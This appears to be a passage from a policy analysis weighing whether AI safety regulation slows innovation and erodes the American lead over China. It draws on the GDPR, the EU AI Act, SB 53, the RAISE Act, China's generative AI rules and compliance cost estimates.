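There is also direct evidence that the GDPR did some harm. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by about half. Some of these apps may have been little loss, because they had few users or misused personal data. Still, Bradford's four causes show only that other factors mattered too, not that regulation was harmless.

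The AI Act can't explain why Europe has so few frontier developers. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already far ahead. They also apply to American companies that sell in Europe, so a developer can't avoid them by building its models elsewhere. The Act could still make it harder for a European company to catch up, because a small developer has less revenue to pay for compliance.

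### Whether good rules speed companies up

Abiri argues that the case for deregulation rests on three assumptions: a lead will last, rules cause serious delay, and being first makes a country safer even if it rushes. He rejects all three and argues that well-designed regulation can speed up innovation rather than delay it.

One of his examples is the American Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the most recent period he cites. Another is the British financial regulator's sandbox, where companies test new products under supervision. Companies in the sandbox got authorisation about 40 per cent faster than under the usual procedure. He also reports that IBM took 58 per cent less time to clear outside data for use after it adopted common standards for recording where data came from.

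These examples show that good procedures work better than bad ones, but not that a company with a safety review is faster than one without. The FDA became quicker at reviewing drugs, but a drug maker would be quicker still if it could skip the review. IBM was following cross-industry standards, not a law. Cruz cites British sandboxes too, but as an alternative to regulation, which he can do because a sandbox both supervises companies and relaxes the rules for them.

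Regulation can also change what companies invent. In 1974 Congress limited how much cardholders had to pay when someone used their credit cards fraudulently. According to *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter article from Navigating AI Risks, payment networks then bore more of the losses and developed one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, to detect fraud. A rule that made AI developers pay for damage by their agents might similarly produce better ways to control agents. But nobody can count on this, and new safety technology may arrive too late to make up for the delay the rule causes.

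Abiri admits that bad regulation can be very expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most, and many stopped offering some kinds of loans.

Abiri's argument about safety can hold even if rules slow a country down. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safeguards gets a short advantage and still faces the dangers. He lists these as cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody can control. This is a good objection to claim 5, although American rules would protect Americans from only some of these dangers. They wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that can help people make weapons, but they could delay the first such model and give defenders more time.

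Staying ahead may also require more rules. Lawfare points out that the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, is complicated legislation, and that a proposed law would require advanced chips to report their location so that officials could enforce export controls. Deregulators who support such measures already accept that a rule's effect on a country's lead depends on its content.

### What the laws require

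California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

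SB 53 doesn't require companies to get official approval before training or releasing a model. Each company writes its own safety plan and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes and explains the change. The law therefore wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from giving up its pledge to pause. If developers weaken their plans to compete with each other, the public will at least be able to see the changes.

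New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban but kept the duties to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours.

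The EU requires more. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

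In July 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the AI Act, in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Manufacturers that build AI into regulated products such as lifts got until August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place. Lawmakers wanted to make European companies more competitive, and the technical standards those companies needed weren't ready. The delay shows that the EU felt some pressure to deregulate, but not that the postponed rules had put Europe at a disadvantage yet, since they hadn't begun to apply.

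### What compliance costs

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used several language models in 2025 to estimate how long it would take to comply with AI bills. For the RAISE Act, before Hochul's changes, the estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000.

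That is about 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, roughly 9,000 times as much. The cost estimate is unreliable because language models produced it, and good lawyers charge more than $200 an hour. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be a small expense for a frontier developer. The largest developers were also publishing safety plans before any law required them to.

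The European high-risk rules could matter more for smaller companies. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an example AI system priced at €170,000, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these would raise the price by 5 to 9 per cent. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, though many manufacturers already have one.

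The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used figures from that study to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. The study's researchers replied that this was an exaggeration. These costs fall mostly on companies that apply AI in areas such as hiring or medicine, so they are a bigger problem in a race to spread the use of AI than in a race to build AGI.

### How China regulates its developers

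China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must register its algorithm, pass a security assessment and make sure the answers reflect "core socialist values". Much of this is censorship, which does little to prevent a cyberattack, but complying still takes time and money.

Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators assessed it, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri cites. Approvals then became faster. Eleven companies had approval by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models received approval within weeks once the paperwork was standardised.

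The delay hurt Baidu less than the same delay would have hurt an American company. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so Baidu's potential customers couldn't switch to it, and Chinese competitors also needed approval. But Baidu had shown its chatbot before most of those competitors, and some of them were ready by the time the government let everyone launch. A rule that applies to every company can protect the whole industry from being undercut and still cause the leading company to lose its advantage.

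The rules cover services for the public, so developers could keep training models while they waited. DeepSeek released R1 seventeen months after the rules took effect. Nobody knows whether the model would have come out sooner without them, but they didn't prevent Chinese companies from catching up with much of the American frontier.

Competition has also softened China's rules. The government's first draft would have required a licence for every service and made developers guarantee that their output was true. It dropped both demands in July 2023, and Reuters called the final version "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China is deliberately lenient to give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But the government gave up only the rules that got in the way of development and kept the ones that protect the Communist Party, so a government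 can evidently regulate what it cares about while it competes.

### How much delay a lead can absorb

The delay a safety rule causes matters more to a frontier developer than the paperwork. A rule can postpone each release by a fixed period or slow the research itself, and these affect a lead very differently. The table assumes that the United States is six months ahead and that China has no similar rule, keeps its pace, and doesn't depend on copying American models.

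| Invented American rule | What it does to a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Leaves it almost unchanged |
| Developers wait 30 days before each release | Cuts it to five months, once |
| Safety work slows research by 10 per cent | Uses it up in five years |
| Safety work slows research by 17 per cent | Uses it up in three years |
| Developers stop training frontier models | Uses it up in six months |

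The fourth row gives a rough upper limit on the effect of the kind of monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026. If every experiment needs 20 per cent more computing power because of monitoring, a developer with a fixed supply of chips can run about 17 per cent fewer experiments. The real effect would be smaller, because OpenAI's estimate applies only to some models and developers can buy more chips.

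Delaying a model's release reduces a country's lead by even less than the table suggests, because the developer and the government can use the model during the delay. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release, according to a Politico report that Ferguson quotes. Even if every company had to do this, the United States would keep most of its lead over China.

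Claim 4 is therefore false for laws like SB 53 and probably true for a long training halt that binds only one country. The laws that California and New York passed for frontier developers belong at the top of the table, though Cruz writes about state AI laws as if they belonged near the bottom.

In 2023 Navigating AI Risks argued for regulation on the grounds that reporting duties would have little effect on the pace of research and that the American lead was large enough to allow stricter rules. The first argument still looks right. The second is much less convincing now, because it relied partly on the weakness of China's best alternative to ChatGPT, and the lead is down to four to eight months.

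### One rule for every American developer

Many safety rules might even reduce the pressure on companies. If two American developers each skip a two-week test because they expect the other to skip it, a federal law requiring both to run it would leave the leader as far ahead as before. In the example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, a law also did much more good when it covered both teams.

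American companies have taken first place from one another within weeks, but the best Chinese models are months behind. An American company that delays a model by six weeks may therefore fall behind another American company, but it is much less likely to fall behind a Chinese one. For delays of that length, most of the competitive pressure on leading American developers comes from one another, and Congress could relieve it. Chinese competitors would become the bigger worry only if the delay approached the length of the American lead, or where companies were competing for customers who mainly want a cheap model.

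Companies that agree on the need for a common rule could still fight hard over where to set its thresholds. A test that costs every developer $5 million is a much heavier burden for a small company, so lawmakers usually exempt small ones. If a rule applies only above a certain level of capability, the leader reaches that level first and has to stop for tests while the others catch up.

Companies want one national set of rules instead of fifty state ones. Google asked the White House for a "unified national framework". The Senate Commerce Committee's 2025 press release supporting the moratorium on state laws, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, described those laws as "inconsistent and conflicting". But the moratorium contained no national rule.

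The United States has often set common rules for competitors. Ferguson mentions that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined an institute that monitors safety. Brokers, airlines and electricity companies also have bodies that combine industry supervision with government enforcement. He quotes Andy Hall's list of what such a system needs: independent experts, consequences for staying out, enough members to prevent free-riding, and regulators, insurers or courts to back it up. AI has nothing comparable, and CAISI, the government centre that tests models, has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a top lab earns.

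### Whether rivalry with China prevents a national rule

Ferguson thinks Washington leaves American companies alone largely because of the race with China. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* summarizes his view that the race between the countries largely explains the one between the companies, so neither can be controlled without an agreement with China. If he is right, a national rule would work, but Congress won't pass one until relations with China improve.

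Ferguson's best evidence is what the White House says. In March 2026 it asked Congress to block state laws in the name of AI dominance, and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. Trump also cited the lead over China when he postponed the order on voluntary reviews. But Politico, which Ferguson cites too, reported that the postponement followed opposition from David Sacks, so China may not have been the deciding factor.

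American reluctance to regulate technology is also older than the rivalry with China. Congress protected internet companies from liability in the 1990s, when no Chinese company threatened them. At a 2012 privacy hearing, Marsha Blackburn, then a member of the House, warned that under the European model "revenues fall and innovation stalls". Cruz presents the hands-off policy of the 1990s as a success to repeat. If Congress avoided such rules without a race, the race can't fully explain why it avoids them now.

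Governments under the same pressure have also made different choices. Biden's officials worried about China at least as much as Trump's do, yet in October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. China regulates its companies while it tries to catch up. American states have pursued regulation too. Ferguson himself reports about 370 AI measures in state legislatures in 2026, nearly a third of them from Republican-controlled chambers. Regulating is easier for states because they aren't responsible for national security, but Biden was responsible for it and still imposed requirements on developers.

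Congress could therefore require testing, incident reports or a month's wait without an agreement with China and without giving up the American lead. The obstacles are mainly domestic: companies lobby against such a law, the president dislikes regulation, and the country has a long habit of leaving technology alone. Ferguson's reply is much stronger when applied to a limit on training. No American government is likely to accept a limit that would use up the country's lead in six months unless China accepts one too and each country can check that the other is complying.
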